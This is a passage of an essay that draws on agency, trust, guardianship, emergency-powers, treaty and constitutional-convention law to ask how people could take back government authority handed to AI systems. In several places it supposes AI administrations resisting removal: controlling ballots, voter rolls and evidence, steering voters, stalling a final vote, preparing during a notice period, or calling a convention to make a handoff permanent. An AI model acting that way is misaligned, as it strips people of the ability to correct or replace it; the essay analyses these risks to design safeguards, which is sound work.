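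After a company revokes an agent's authority, other people may still reasonably believe the agent has it. Suppose a company has let an AI system buy from its suppliers for two years and revokes that authority on Monday. On Tuesday the system places an order with a supplier who hasn't heard. If agency law applied to the system, the company would probably have to pay, because its past conduct gave the supplier reason to believe the system could buy on its behalf. This is called apparent authority, and it lasts until the supplier's belief stops being reasonable. The agent must also have notice of the revocation before it takes effect. For a system that runs as thousands of copies and deals with millions of people, notifying all the copies and people could be most of the work of revoking its authority.

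People can usually revoke a power they have delegated, but the main exception is a power given as security. A borrower might give a lender the power to sell her house if she stops paying. The lender holds this power for its protection, so she can't cancel it, even before she defaults. The power ends when she repays the debt, when using it becomes illegal or impossible, or when the lender gives it up.

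The treaty enforcer in *AI 2040: Plan A* would hold a very similar power. The United States would grant the enforcer authority partly to protect China, and China would do the same for the United States. By analogy with the American Law Institute's rules, neither country could revoke its own grant. The enforcer couldn't give up the power on its own either, because a holder can't surrender a power that protects someone else without that person's consent. Private law therefore already has a precedent for joint consent, the best compromise available for the treaty problem.

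Courts are wary of irrevocable powers. Shareholders can irrevocably appoint a proxy to vote their shares, but Delaware courts require plain and unambiguous language and a proxy holder with a sufficient interest of its own in the matter. The courts reason that an owner who can't dismiss the proxy gives up oversight, which makes their interests more likely to diverge. Someone defending an irrevocable grant to an AI system would similarly have to say whose interest it secured. That would be easy if the grant were part of a treaty, but much harder if a government simply expected the AI system to decide better than its officials, unless AI systems had by then acquired property or rights of their own.

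Agency law also assumes that the principal, the person who delegates the power, can supervise the agent. If the principal permanently loses the capacity to make some decision, the agent's authority to make it for them ends once the agent learns of this, unless the principal agreed otherwise in writing. Many people do agree otherwise, because they want someone they trust to manage their money if they develop dementia. The agent may then keep that power after the one person who could have dismissed them has lost the ability to do so.

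### Removing a trustee

In a trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to another (the trustee) to manage for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). The trustee normally follows the terms of the trust instead of day-to-day orders. A trustee is therefore a better model than an agent for the AI systems Adelstein has in mind, which would govern well without taking instructions from the people they govern.

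Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. Utah's version, in the Utah Code's *Revocation or amendment of revocable trust* (2025), lets the settlor, the person who created the trust, revoke it unless its terms expressly make it irrevocable. The settlor doesn't have to show that the trustee did anything wrong. Unless the terms prescribe an exclusive method, the settlor can use any method that gives clear and convincing evidence of what they want. The trustee must then deliver the property as the settlor directs, but is not liable for anything it did before it knew of the revocation.

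The older rule was the reverse. According to PTM Trust and Estate Law, a Florida trust created before July 2007 is irrevocable unless the settlor reserved a right to revoke it. Two trusts with the same wording, made a month apart, could therefore differ in whether anyone can end them. The default would matter even more for handoff by drift, where there are no written terms to override it.

When a trust is irrevocable, a court can still remove the trustee. Under the Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* (2025), the settlor, a fellow trustee or a qualified beneficiary can ask for this, and the court can also act on its own initiative. It needs one of four grounds:

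- The trustee has committed a serious breach of trust.
- Trustees who share the job cooperate so badly that the trust suffers.
- The trustee is unfit, unwilling or persistently ineffective, and removal would best serve the beneficiaries.
- Circumstances have changed substantially, or all the qualified beneficiaries want the trustee gone. The court must then also find that removal best serves all of them and fits the purpose of the trust, and that a suitable replacement is available.

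If nobody asks and the court doesn't act, the trustee stays.

The court can protect the property before it reaches a final decision. In Michigan, Greenleaf Trust notes, it can suspend the trustee, forbid particular acts or demand accounts. A similar power would be useful in a dispute over an AI administration, which might otherwise control the assets and the evidence until the dispute ended.

But removing a trustee normally passes control of the property to another trustee, much as the government replaces its AI tax administrator with a different company's system. It doesn't give the property back to the settlor. If no human could do the job, a court that removed an AI trustee would have to appoint another AI. The court would also have to be independent of the trustee, and few courts would be if the trustee ran the whole government.

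### Asking a court for one's rights back

A guardian, by contrast, gets power from a court, which finds that an adult cannot manage some or all of their own affairs and appoints someone to decide for them. To end the guardianship, the adult must persuade a court to restore their rights. If nobody asks a court to end it, guardianship usually lasts a lifetime, according to *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018), a brief by two lawyers at the American Bar Association.

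A court can restore the rights of someone under guardianship if they have regained the ability to make decisions, if they now have enough support to decide without a guardian, or if new evidence shows that they never met the criteria for guardianship. States differ on who has to prove what. Two follow a model law under which the person only has to present a plausible case, and anyone who objects must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the guardianship should continue. Seven require the person to show that restoration is more likely than not justified, and eight require them to show it by clear and convincing evidence. Most other states set no standard in their statutes.

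People who try to end their guardianship also face practical obstacles, according to the National Council on Disability's *Beyond Guardianship*. Seventeen states require or allow courts to block petitions to end guardianship for up to a year. Only twelve state statutes require the court to appoint a lawyer. The guardian can often oppose the petition and charge the legal costs to the person's estate. In one case, a court kept on the lawyer it had appointed for a person under guardianship, and that lawyer then testified that the client still needed a guardian. The client won after several hearings, but the lawyer was paid from the client's own money. Another person told the council that it took three years to get her rights back.

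Few people have a lawyer at the start either. Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024) reports on a review of 2,334 cases filed in Maine between 2019 and 2021 that found 75 percent of the adults had no attorney.

The data on restoration are poor. A 2017 study by the American Bar Association and Virginia Tech obtained court records from only four states, which together had 275 restorations over three years. The typical person was about 40, lived at home, had a mental illness and got their rights back after two to five years. Few had dementia. In North Carolina, which also recorded unsuccessful petitions, courts granted about three-quarters of 223 petitions between 2010 and 2015. Nobody can calculate a restoration rate from these figures because, as the Legal Services Corporation points out, nobody knows how many American adults are under guardianship.

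North Carolina's success rate is less encouraging than it looks, because most of the successful cases in the study were uncontested and guardians brought about 40 percent of them. The study also found that petitions succeeded 50 percent of the time when the guardian supported them and 33 percent when the guardian objected. Both figures are well below North Carolina's, so they presumably come from a group of harder cases. People whose guardians refuse to help may never file a petition.

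This is the hard case for people who have come to depend on AI systems. After 30 years of AI government, they might have to show that they could do a job none of them had ever done. The National Council on Disability cites research linking guardianship to passivity and a reduced ability to function, so guardianship may help cause the incapacity that justifies it. People governed by AI would also have to ask for power from an AI system, or at least in front of one, that knew more than they did and controlled the budget. A person under guardianship at least has the case decided by a judge who doesn't depend on the guardian.

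One important strength of guardianship law is that people don't lose control of their decisions just because a guardian would make better ones. Many adults would be richer if an accountant controlled their spending, but no court would appoint one for that reason. People might be able to take back power from a superhuman system if they only had to show that they could govern acceptably, but they would always fail if they had to show that they governed better than the system.

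They might also pass it with help. In Indiana, a court ended the guardianship of 27-year-old Jamie Beck after she showed that she could make her own decisions with the help of chosen supporters. Wood and Pogach describe a similar decision about an older adult in Washington, DC, in June 2018. People retaking power could likewise keep AI systems as advisers, as long as they didn't simply approve whatever the systems recommended.

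### Authority that expires

Agents, trustees and guardians all keep their power if nobody acts. A sunset clause instead sets a date on which authority ends unless someone renews it. This is attractive for a handoff to AI because people wouldn't have to agree that something had gone wrong to take back control, and opponents of reversal would have to win a vote instead of just blocking one. Some American states apply the same idea to their constitutions by asking voters at fixed intervals whether to call a convention.

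Even when a power does lapse, the lapse can be incomplete. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which gave investigators broad access to business records, lapsed in March 2020 after Congress had extended it several times. But the sunset clause let investigators keep using the power in investigations begun before then. An AI administration would have far more unfinished business, so a clause that let it complete whatever it had started could keep it in office for years.

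Legislatures have another advantage over private parties. A legislature generally cannot bind its successors, so if one passes a law giving AI systems authority "permanently", the next can repeal it by an ordinary vote, though the law stays in force until a legislature does so.

The United States Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) but limited it. In 1795 Georgia's legislature had sold a huge area of land cheaply to companies that had bribed many of its members. The next legislature repealed the sale. The court ruled that Georgia couldn't take the land back from later buyers who had known nothing about the bribes. A legislature that repealed an AI system's authority might similarly be able to stop new decisions but not recover what the system had already sold or promised to others. If the handoff were part of the constitution, an ordinary repeal wouldn't be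 enough to end it.

### The National Emergencies Act

The best-documented attempt to make delegated power expire is an American law of 1976. When a president declares a national emergency, he can use powers that various statutes reserve for emergencies. In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began studying the effects of ending the only emergency then known to be in force, which President Truman had declared in 1950 over "communist imperialism". The committee found three others still in force, concerning a banking crisis, a postal strike and foreign trade.

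Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act, which ended the old emergencies and put three checks on new ones. Majorities in both chambers could end an emergency at any time. Congress had to meet every six months to consider doing so. Each emergency would lapse after a year unless the president gave notice that it would continue.

The first check depended on a concurrent resolution, which, as Just Security explains, the president couldn't veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar device in *INS v. Chadha*. The attorney general had allowed Jagdish Chadha, an immigrant, to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had overruled that decision by its own vote. The court held that Congress can't change people's legal position with a vote like this. It has to pass a bill and send it to the president to sign or veto.

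In 1985 Congress therefore amended the act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Under the 1976 design, a majority in Congress could end an emergency even if the president disagreed. After 1985, a president who wanted to keep an emergency needed the support of only slightly more than a third of one chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the amendment's sponsor, Senator Charles Mathias, argued that little would change in practice, because a Congress and a president who disagreed would reach the same impasse either way. He was mistaken, because the 1976 design let the majority prevail.

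In 2019, Congress voted twice to end a national emergency and failed both times because it could not override the president's veto. President Trump had declared the emergency at the southern border in February to pay for a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the day after the Senate vote. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, by 54 to 41 in the Senate and 236 to 174 in the House. Trump vetoed that one too, and the Senate's 53 to 36 vote to override also fell short of two-thirds.

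Under the 1976 rules, the emergency would have ended in March if members had voted the same way knowing that their votes would count. Instead it lasted until January 2021, when President Biden ended it on his first day in office. Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025. The first emergency ended because voters replaced the person who held the power. They would not have that chance with unelected AI systems.

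The six-month review also failed, though less visibly. The act says that each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee met in two consecutive review periods in 1979 and 1980 to consider the emergency over Iran, under a chairman who had helped to design the law. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting until 2005. Congress now treats the review as an opportunity to vote, not a duty. The House has also switched off the act's fast-track procedure when its majority didn't want further votes, as in 2019 and 2021. Each chamber can change its own rules, so it could also switch off a procedure for reviewing a handoff to AI.

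That leaves the annual lapse, which fails because the person who holds the power also renews it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) shows that presidents have renewed the emergency over Iranian government property since November 1979. One of the few emergencies to lapse, over Russian uranium, did so in June 2013, when a newer emergency already protected the same property. Another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because a renewal notice came late, but the president renewed it anyway, and it was still in force in 2026.

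The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counts 48 emergencies in force. According to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*, George W. Bush declared 14 emergencies and Barack Obama declared 12, each over eight years. Joe Biden declared 11 in four years, and Trump had declared 21 by the time of that report, eight of them in his second term.

In September 2026 Trump renewed the national emergency declared after the September 11 attacks for the 25th year in a row. A companion order on terrorist financing became permanent without anyone deciding that it should, according to Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Officials kept renewing it, she wrote, because "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic". Presidents have also used it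 for purposes that its drafters never had in mind. If an AI system ran the power grid or the tax system, its authority would be even harder to let lapse, and its duties could grow in the same way.

Long renewal isn't always a failure, because most of these emergencies support economic sanctions that Congress often wants to continue. When the House voted in July 2023 on ending five of the emergencies, including ones concerning Libya and Yemen, no resolution got more than 30 votes. Presidents were also fairly restrained for decades. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) counts only five declarations before 2019 that didn't involve the main sanctions law, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. But the act didn't require that restraint, so it was no help once a president abandoned it.

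The only emergency Congress has ended by resolution is the one over COVID-19, in 2023, and Biden signed that resolution. According to FreightWaves' *House votes to overturn Trump’s tariffs on imports from Canada* (2026), the House voted 219 to 211 in February 2026 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, far short of a veto-proof majority. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the sanctions law didn't authorise tariffs, so it could stop that use of the power without deciding whether there was an emergency.

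The obvious fix is to let someone other than the president decide whether an emergency continues. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urges Congress to start reform now. His proposals, developed with the legal scholar Joshua Braver, include short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). If Congress had to approve each renewal, a president would need the support of a majority in both chambers to continue an emergency, rather than a third of one chamber.

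For a handoff, the equivalent would be a lapse that neither the AI systems nor an official who relied on them could prevent alone. The *Chadha* ruling removed Congress's check but left the president's power in place. To avoid the same result, people could also write the grant of authority so that it lapses if a court strikes down the means of ending it.

### Emergency powers and democratic decline

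*Autocratization by Decree* (2021), by Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. The wider record shows this higher risk even though the United States has lived under permanent emergencies for decades without becoming a dictatorship.

The figure is a relative one. If a democracy's chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year were 4 percent, it would be 7 percent under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without serious damage. (The 4 percent is invented for illustration.)

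It is also hard to tell how much of the difference the emergencies cause. Governments declare them during wars, uprisings and economic collapses, which can themselves damage democracy. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts also has a reason to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for crises they can measure, but not easily for a leader's intentions, and nobody can assign emergencies to countries at random. The study is therefore decent evidence that emergency power and democratic decline occur together, but weaker evidence that the power causes the decline.

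Handing government decisions to AI systems during an arms race or a war calls for care, because some of the officials who draft the terms will want power they never have to return.

### Leaving a treaty

States also delegate power to international bodies. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member state leave by following its own constitutional rules and notifying the European Council, which consists mainly of the members' leaders. The state doesn't have to give a reason or prove wrongdoing by the union. Giving notice changes the default from staying to leaving. Membership then ends when a withdrawal agreement takes effect or, if there is none, after two years, unless the state and all the other members agree to extend the period.

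The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 that it would leave the EU. A group of mostly Scottish politicians then went to court to find out whether it could withdraw that notice. The Council and the European Commission argued that it would need the other members' unanimous consent, since otherwise a state could repeatedly give and withdraw notice to extract concessions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Wightman* in December 2018 that a state can withdraw its notice without that consent at any time before it has left, as long as the withdrawal is unconditional and follows a decision under the state's own constitutional rules. The United Kingdom never used this right and left in January 2020, after three extensions of the deadline.

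A similar procedure would suit people who worry about reversing a good handoff by mistake. They could start the process, study the evidence for two years and cancel if the alarm proved false. But hostile AI systems could use those two years to prepare, whereas the EU couldn't use them to prevent the United Kingdom from leaving. A notice period therefore works best when the main worry is human error, and it should probably come with limits on what the AI systems may do in the meantime.

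If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to. American law was more lenient in a dispute between New Jersey and New York, which had set up a commission in 1953 to police their shared port. Their agreement had no exit clause, and New York objected when New Jersey tried to leave. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that New Jersey could leave, partly because it was unlikely to have meant to give up its sovereign authority forever. Two governments that created an AI enforcer without mentioning withdrawal could fall under the stricter Vienna Convention rule.

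### What AI law requires

Current AI law is mostly about whether people can oversee a system or find out that something has gone wrong. The EU AI Act goes furthest. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, including some that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The rules for these systems phase in over several years. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and resist the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override or reverse its output, choose not to use it in a particular situation, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control.

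"Reverse" here refers to a single output, such as a rejected benefits claim. Article 14 doesn't require an organisation to be able to take back the whole job. Article 26 comes a little closer, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a benefits office could meet that requirement with three well-trained supervisors, who could not process a million claims themselves if they switched the system off.

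American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. They must normally report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes broadly similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Under either law, officials would learn that a developer had lost control of a model, but neither law requires the developer to be able to shut the model down, let alone return decisions to people. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

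The law that comes closest to requiring preparation for reversal is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 to banks and other financial firms that depend on outside technology suppliers. For critical functions, a firm must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business, either by moving the work to another supplier or by bringing it back in-house. A plan to switch to another AI supplier would satisfy the act, but the bank must still work out in advance who would do the job if the current supplier were gone. None of the three AI laws requires this planning.

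## What constitutional conventions do and how they are called

A court can remove a trustee, and a legislature can repeal a law that gave power to an official. If AI systems ran the whole government, there might be no court or legislature outside their control. People have had the same difficulty with human rulers, and have sometimes dealt with it by calling a constitutional convention. The delegates claim authority directly from the people, so in theory they can replace a government that would never vote to replace itself.

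### The power to make a constitution

The French clergyman Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the best-known account of that authority in 1789, when France was about to hold its first Estates-General since 1614. The assembly had three orders, the clergy, the nobility and the commoners. Each order traditionally had one vote, so the two privileged orders could outvote the commoners. Sieyès asked how France could end any abuse while the people who profited from it kept a veto.

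Sieyès distinguished the powers that a constitution grants, such as those of parliaments and courts, from constituent power, the power to make or remake the constitution itself. He argued that constituent power belongs to the nation and, in a line Kalyvas quotes in *Constituent Power*, that it "is not subordinated to a previous constitution". On this view, the old voting rules couldn't stop the French from writing new ones.

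People don't use this power in everyday government. *Constituent Power* (2020), a history of the idea, explains that the people were meant to stop using it once a constitution took effect and leave representatives to govern within the limits they had set. An AI government would be in the same position as those representatives. It might make every law and run every department, but it would have no right to decide whether it stayed in office.

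But if no earlier rule binds the people when they make a constitution, none settles who may speak for them. This gap in the theory is dangerous because a president who has won a single referendum can claim to speak for the people, as one did in Venezuela.

### Power held on trust

A century before Sieyès, the English philosopher John Locke compared governments to trustees. His *Second Treatise* argues that lawmakers hold their power for certain ends, and that if they plainly neglect or oppose those ends, the power returns to the people, who may place it wherever they think safest. Locke adds that the people judge whether the trust has been broken, since anyone who appoints a deputy must be able to dismiss him.

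Locke expected readers to object that people are ignorant and always discontented, so no government would last. He replied that people are very slow to act. They put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and rise only when a long series of abuses makes their rulers' purpose obvious. He compared them to a passenger on a ship whose captain keeps steering for Algiers. Bad winds and leaks sometimes force the captain off course, but he always returns to it, and eventually the passenger can't help concluding that Algiers is where he is being taken.

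That test is sensible when people can see where their government is heading. It works badly if their only information about this comes from the government itself, as it might under an AI government. Locke wrote that telling people they may choose a new government once they are already in chains is "rather Mockery than Relief", so they must also have a right to prevent tyranny. He thought that if rulers use force to stop a legislature from meeting, the people may use force to restore it, but they would probably lose against AI systems that controlled the weapons.

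Locke also distinguished between permanent and temporary grants of power. If people give power to an assembly and its successors for ever, they can't take it back while that government lasts, unless it betrays its trust. If they give it for a limited time, it returns to them when the time is up, even if nobody has done wrong. By this rule, people who had permanently given power to an honest but mediocre AI government couldn't take that power back.

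### Should a constitution expire?

Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to have such a time limit. In a letter of September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he starts from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but not bind those who come after them.

Jefferson used death rates to calculate how long a constitution or law should last. Suppose, he wrote, that a whole generation came of age on the same day at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 its members could make commitments for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. In a real society people die and come of age every day, so the term is always the same length, ending when most of the adults alive at its start are dead. Using a French mortality table, Jefferson calculated that this takes 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Every constitution and law would then expire, he argued,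 and anyone who went on enforcing it would be relying on force rather than right.

Jefferson also explained that a power of repeal is no substitute, because "the people cannot assemble themselves" and their representatives are chosen unequally, controlled by factions and sometimes bribed. A law therefore stays in force without effort from its supporters unless its opponents overcome all these obstacles.

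His calculation would not work for an electorate made up mostly of AI systems, because if the voters never died, most of those who had agreed to the constitution would always remain. But his argument about repeal doesn't depend on voters dying, and it seems even stronger when the government is far more capable than the people trying to remove it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison raises three practical objections to constitutions that expire. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. The revisions would create factions that might not otherwise exist. And if people failed to agree on a replacement in time, there would be no government at all.

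Madison also replied that the factions and procedural hurdles Jefferson blamed for making bad laws hard to repeal would also make good laws hard to renew before they expired. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, because the laws protecting it might lapse. He preferred to assume that people who don't object to a law have consented to it.

Each man identified a real danger in the other's rule, and both dangers apply to a handoff to AI. An AI government's authority could run out before anyone was ready to take over. And if silence counts as consent, a handoff that happens by gradual drift is legitimate from the start, because people never object to it all at once.

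Some American states had already tried setting fixed dates for conventions. New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 required a convention after seven years. Georgia's of 1789 required one in 1795, and the delegates to that convention ordered another for 1798 (Dinan 2022, *Explaining the Prevalence of State Constitutional Conventions*). In 1792 New Hampshire switched to asking its voters every seven years whether they wanted a convention. This is a compromise between Jefferson's and Madison's positions, because the constitution stays in force if people do nothing, but the question comes up on schedule without anyone having to campaign for it.

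### Conventions that need the incumbents' help

The United States Constitution has no such schedule. Under Article V, Congress must call a convention to propose amendments if the legislatures of two thirds of the states, now 34, apply for one. An amendment the convention proposes takes effect only if three quarters of the states, now 38, ratify it. George Mason, a delegate from Virginia, pushed for a route like this because he thought an oppressive Congress would never propose the amendments needed to restrain it.

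No convention has ever met this way. Congress proposed all 27 amendments. By 1983, 32 states had applied for a convention on balancing the federal budget, two short of the number required, and then the campaign stalled. Lawyers still disagree about whether the states could limit a convention to one subject. Congress also has to call the convention, so an oppressive Congress of the kind Mason feared could try to obstruct it.

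The states have much more experience with conventions. Dinan counts 250 state conventions since the 1770s. Of these, 77 wrote first constitutions, and 50 were connected with the Civil War and its aftermath. Legislatures chose to call another 82 for other reasons, and the remaining 41 began without a decision by the legislature.

Dinan finds that legislators have usually opposed conventions because delegates might weaken the legislature, take over its agenda or run against its members at the next election. Legislators most often agreed to one when there was no other way to amend the constitution, when they could control the agenda or the choice of delegates, when a governor pressed them, or when a party that had just won power wanted to undo its rivals' work.

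The hardest fights were over electoral districts. As people moved west or into cities, legislators from less populated regions kept seats that the number of people there no longer justified. A convention might take those seats away. Reformers sometimes campaigned for decades, and in a few states there was mob violence or talk of revolution. Even when reformers got a convention, voters might elect its delegates from the same unfair districts. Rhode Island's convention of 1834 couldn't agree on a new plan, and Virginia's of 1829–30 changed very little.

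In Vermont, a council of censors met every seven years and could call a convention without the legislature. It called ten between 1786 and 1870. In the 1960s, courts virtually ordered conventions in Connecticut, New Jersey and Hawaii, partly because judges didn't trust legislatures elected from unfair districts to fix those districts. Another 25 conventions came from scheduled votes like New Hampshire's.

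### Asking the voters on a schedule

Fourteen states now require regular votes on whether to hold a constitutional convention, according to Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention*. Five hold the vote every ten years, Michigan every 16, and eight every 20. The last vote that led to a convention was in Rhode Island in 1984, when about 54 percent voted yes. The convention sent 14 amendments to voters in 1986, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*.

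Voters have rejected conventions almost every time since. concon.info's *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present* lists 36 convention votes between 1986 and 2022, including a few that legislatures arranged. Yes votes outnumbered no votes in only two. In New York in 2017, 83 percent voted no. In 2022, about two thirds or more of voters rejected conventions in Alaska, Missouri and New Hampshire. In Rhode Island in 2024, 62.4 percent voted no, according to the official results in *2024 General Election* (2024).

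Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention on November 3, 2026, the fourth time they had done so since the state adopted its constitution in 1963. With 16 percent of votes counted, 75.6 percent were against, according to WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026).

In Michigan's lopsided campaign, labour unions, business groups and other organisations spent nearly $3 million opposing a convention, according to House (2026) in *Michigan elections*. They said it would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution, perhaps removing the right to abortion that voters had added in 2022. In Alaska's 2022 campaign, one opposition group raised more than $4.5 million, according to AP's *Alaska voters reject constitutional convention*. Supporters there said a convention could do no harm because voters would have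 to approve any changes. Opponents answered that the state could already make specific amendments without reopening the whole constitution.

These results don't prove that scheduled votes are useless. Many of the people who voted no may have liked their constitutions well enough, and voters repeatedly rejecting a convention is different from presidents repeatedly renewing their own emergency powers. But a convention with an open agenda threatens something that nearly every organised group values, so a scheduled vote on AI government would probably do better if it covered only the AI systems' authority.

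The outcomes in the two states that voted yes, Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, are more worrying. Of the people who answered the question, 50.6 percent in Hawaii and 54.4 percent in Maryland voted for a convention, but neither state held one. Concon.info reports that both legislatures argued that the constitution required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, including people who left the question blank. Oklahoma's constitution requires the question to be on the ballot every 20 years, but the legislature hasn't put it there since 1970, even though Oklahomans voted in 1994 to keep the requirement.

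Even a clear yes vote may not be enough to get a convention. Scheduled votes let people ask for one without the legislature's permission, but in Rhode Island the legislature must then pass a law for the election of delegates, as the constitutional text in concon.info's *Rhode Island Constitutional Conventions* shows.

### Limits before and after a convention meets

The political theorist Jon Elster distinguished upstream limits, which someone imposes on a constitutional assembly before it starts work, from downstream limits, which come from the need to have its draft ratified. Somebody other than the assembly has to call it and decide how to choose its members, so some upstream decisions are unavoidable. But assemblies often ignore the instructions they are given. An authority that needs an assembly to solve its problems may be too weak to make the members obey.

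The Philadelphia convention of 1787 is the classic example. Congress called it for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, but the delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Any change to the Articles needed every state's agreement, and Rhode Island, which had already blocked a federal import duty, refused to send delegates. The convention therefore declared that its constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. It also asked special state conventions to ratify it, bypassing legislatures that stood to lose power. The new government began work in 1789 with eleven states. Rhode Island joined in 1790, after the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

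The Philadelphia convention offers some hope to people who have agreed to a bad exit clause, such as one that gives the AI systems a veto, because it shows that a convention with enough support can change a rule meant to stop it. It should also worry anyone who plans a convention on one narrow question about AI, since the delegates might go on to decide many others.

After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, Icelanders elected 25 people, none of them members of parliament, to write a new constitution. The supreme court annulled the election over flaws in how officials had run it, so parliament appointed nearly all the same people to a council. They finished a draft in about four months. In October 2012, around two thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, though only about half the electorate took part.

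The referendum was advisory. Under the existing constitution, parliament had to pass the new text, face an election and then pass it again. Parliament never held a final vote on the draft, and in 2013 voters replaced the governing parties with ones that had little interest in it. The people who controlled the last step stopped the draft by not taking that step, so they never had to defy the voters openly. An AI government could defeat a reversal in the same way.

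Chile's voters had a binding final say on a new constitution and rejected two drafts. In 2020, after mass protests, 78 percent voted to replace the constitution that dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. An elected convention of 155 members, with a strong left-wing contingent, produced a long and ambitious draft, which about 62 percent of voters rejected in September 2022. For the second attempt, politicians set tighter limits in advance. The parties agreed on twelve principles, and experts appointed by Congress wrote a first draft. This time the right dominated the elected council that revised it, and in December 2023 about 56 percent voted no.

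So people can want to end an arrangement and still reject every replacement they are offered. This was tolerable in Chile because the old constitution stayed in force and elected politicians kept governing under it. After a handoff, the same deadlock would leave the AI systems in power until people agreed on what should replace them, which might take a very long time. A vote to retake power should therefore restore a known form of human government, without waiting for voters to agree on a better one.

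In Venezuela, the people in power used conventions to gain more power. The constitution of 1961 did not provide for a constituent assembly, but after Hugo Chávez won the presidency, the supreme court allowed him to ask voters for one. They agreed in April 1999. The electoral system gave Chávez's allies more than 90 percent of the seats, far above their share of the vote. The assembly claimed original constituent power, the unlimited kind that Sieyès had described, and began purging judges and curbing Congress before voters had seen a draft constitution. In December voters approved a constitution that lengthened the presidential term and allowed immediate re-election.

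Chávez had asked voters whether to call a constituent assembly. In 2017, with the opposition in control of the legislature, his successor, Nicolás Maduro, decreed a new one without asking them. The opposition boycotted the election, and Smartmatic, the company that supplied the voting machines, said the government had overstated turnout by at least a million votes. The assembly dismissed the attorney general, who had become a critic of Maduro, and took over the power to make laws. It closed at the end of 2020 without producing a constitution.

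Both episodes suggest that a convention's value as a safeguard depends on who calls it. An AI government, or a politician who controlled one, could call a convention to make a temporary handoff permanent and then cite the people's consent as justification.

### Do people keep the power to remake their government?

Adelstein compares his way of taking back control from AI to a constitutional convention. The comparison holds only if people keep the power to remake their government, a convention can meet without the incumbents' consent, and those who run the state obey the result.

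As a right, the power to remake a government applies well to decisions handed to AI, because neither Locke nor Sieyès thought it depended on the rulers being less intelligent than the people they ruled. Locke also held that nobody can surrender their own preservation to someone else's absolute will, because nobody has the right to give that away. By his reasoning, a handoff that permanently gave up all means of recall would be void, even if everyone had signed it.

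Once AI systems can vote, it is hard to say who the people are. Sieyès wanted to stop a privileged minority from blocking the nation, and in a country with a billion digital citizens, humans might look like that minority. Between 1890 and 1902, five southern American states held conventions that made it harder for Black citizens to vote. Anyone who wants to reserve the power of reversal for humans has to explain how that differs from what those states did.

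### Can a convention meet without the incumbents' consent?

This was only partly true of human governments, as Oklahoma and Maryland show, and it would probably be less true of AI systems. To hold a convention, people need a list of voters, a ballot, an honest count and a way to discuss the candidates. In a state that had handed off most of its work, AI systems might run all of these. They could block a convention without banning it if the question didn't appear on the ballot, as in Oklahoma, or if a legal analysis found that the majority was the wrong kind.

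AI systems might also influence who wins elections. Locke thought a ruler breached the people's trust by corrupting their representatives or telling electors whom to choose. AI systems that advised most voters every day could do something similar without paying or threatening anyone.

State legislators resisted conventions because they had seats and careers to lose. AI systems need not have such interests, and honest ones might organise a vote on their own removal more fairly than any legislature would. People can also rely less on that honesty by keeping the essential parts of a convention under human control, including the date, the voter rolls and the count.

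### Would those who run the state obey?

The comparison between constitutional conventions and taking back control from AI is weakest on enforcement. A convention has no army to enforce its decisions. They take effect because judges apply them, clerks change the forms, and police and soldiers obey the new officeholders instead of the old ones.

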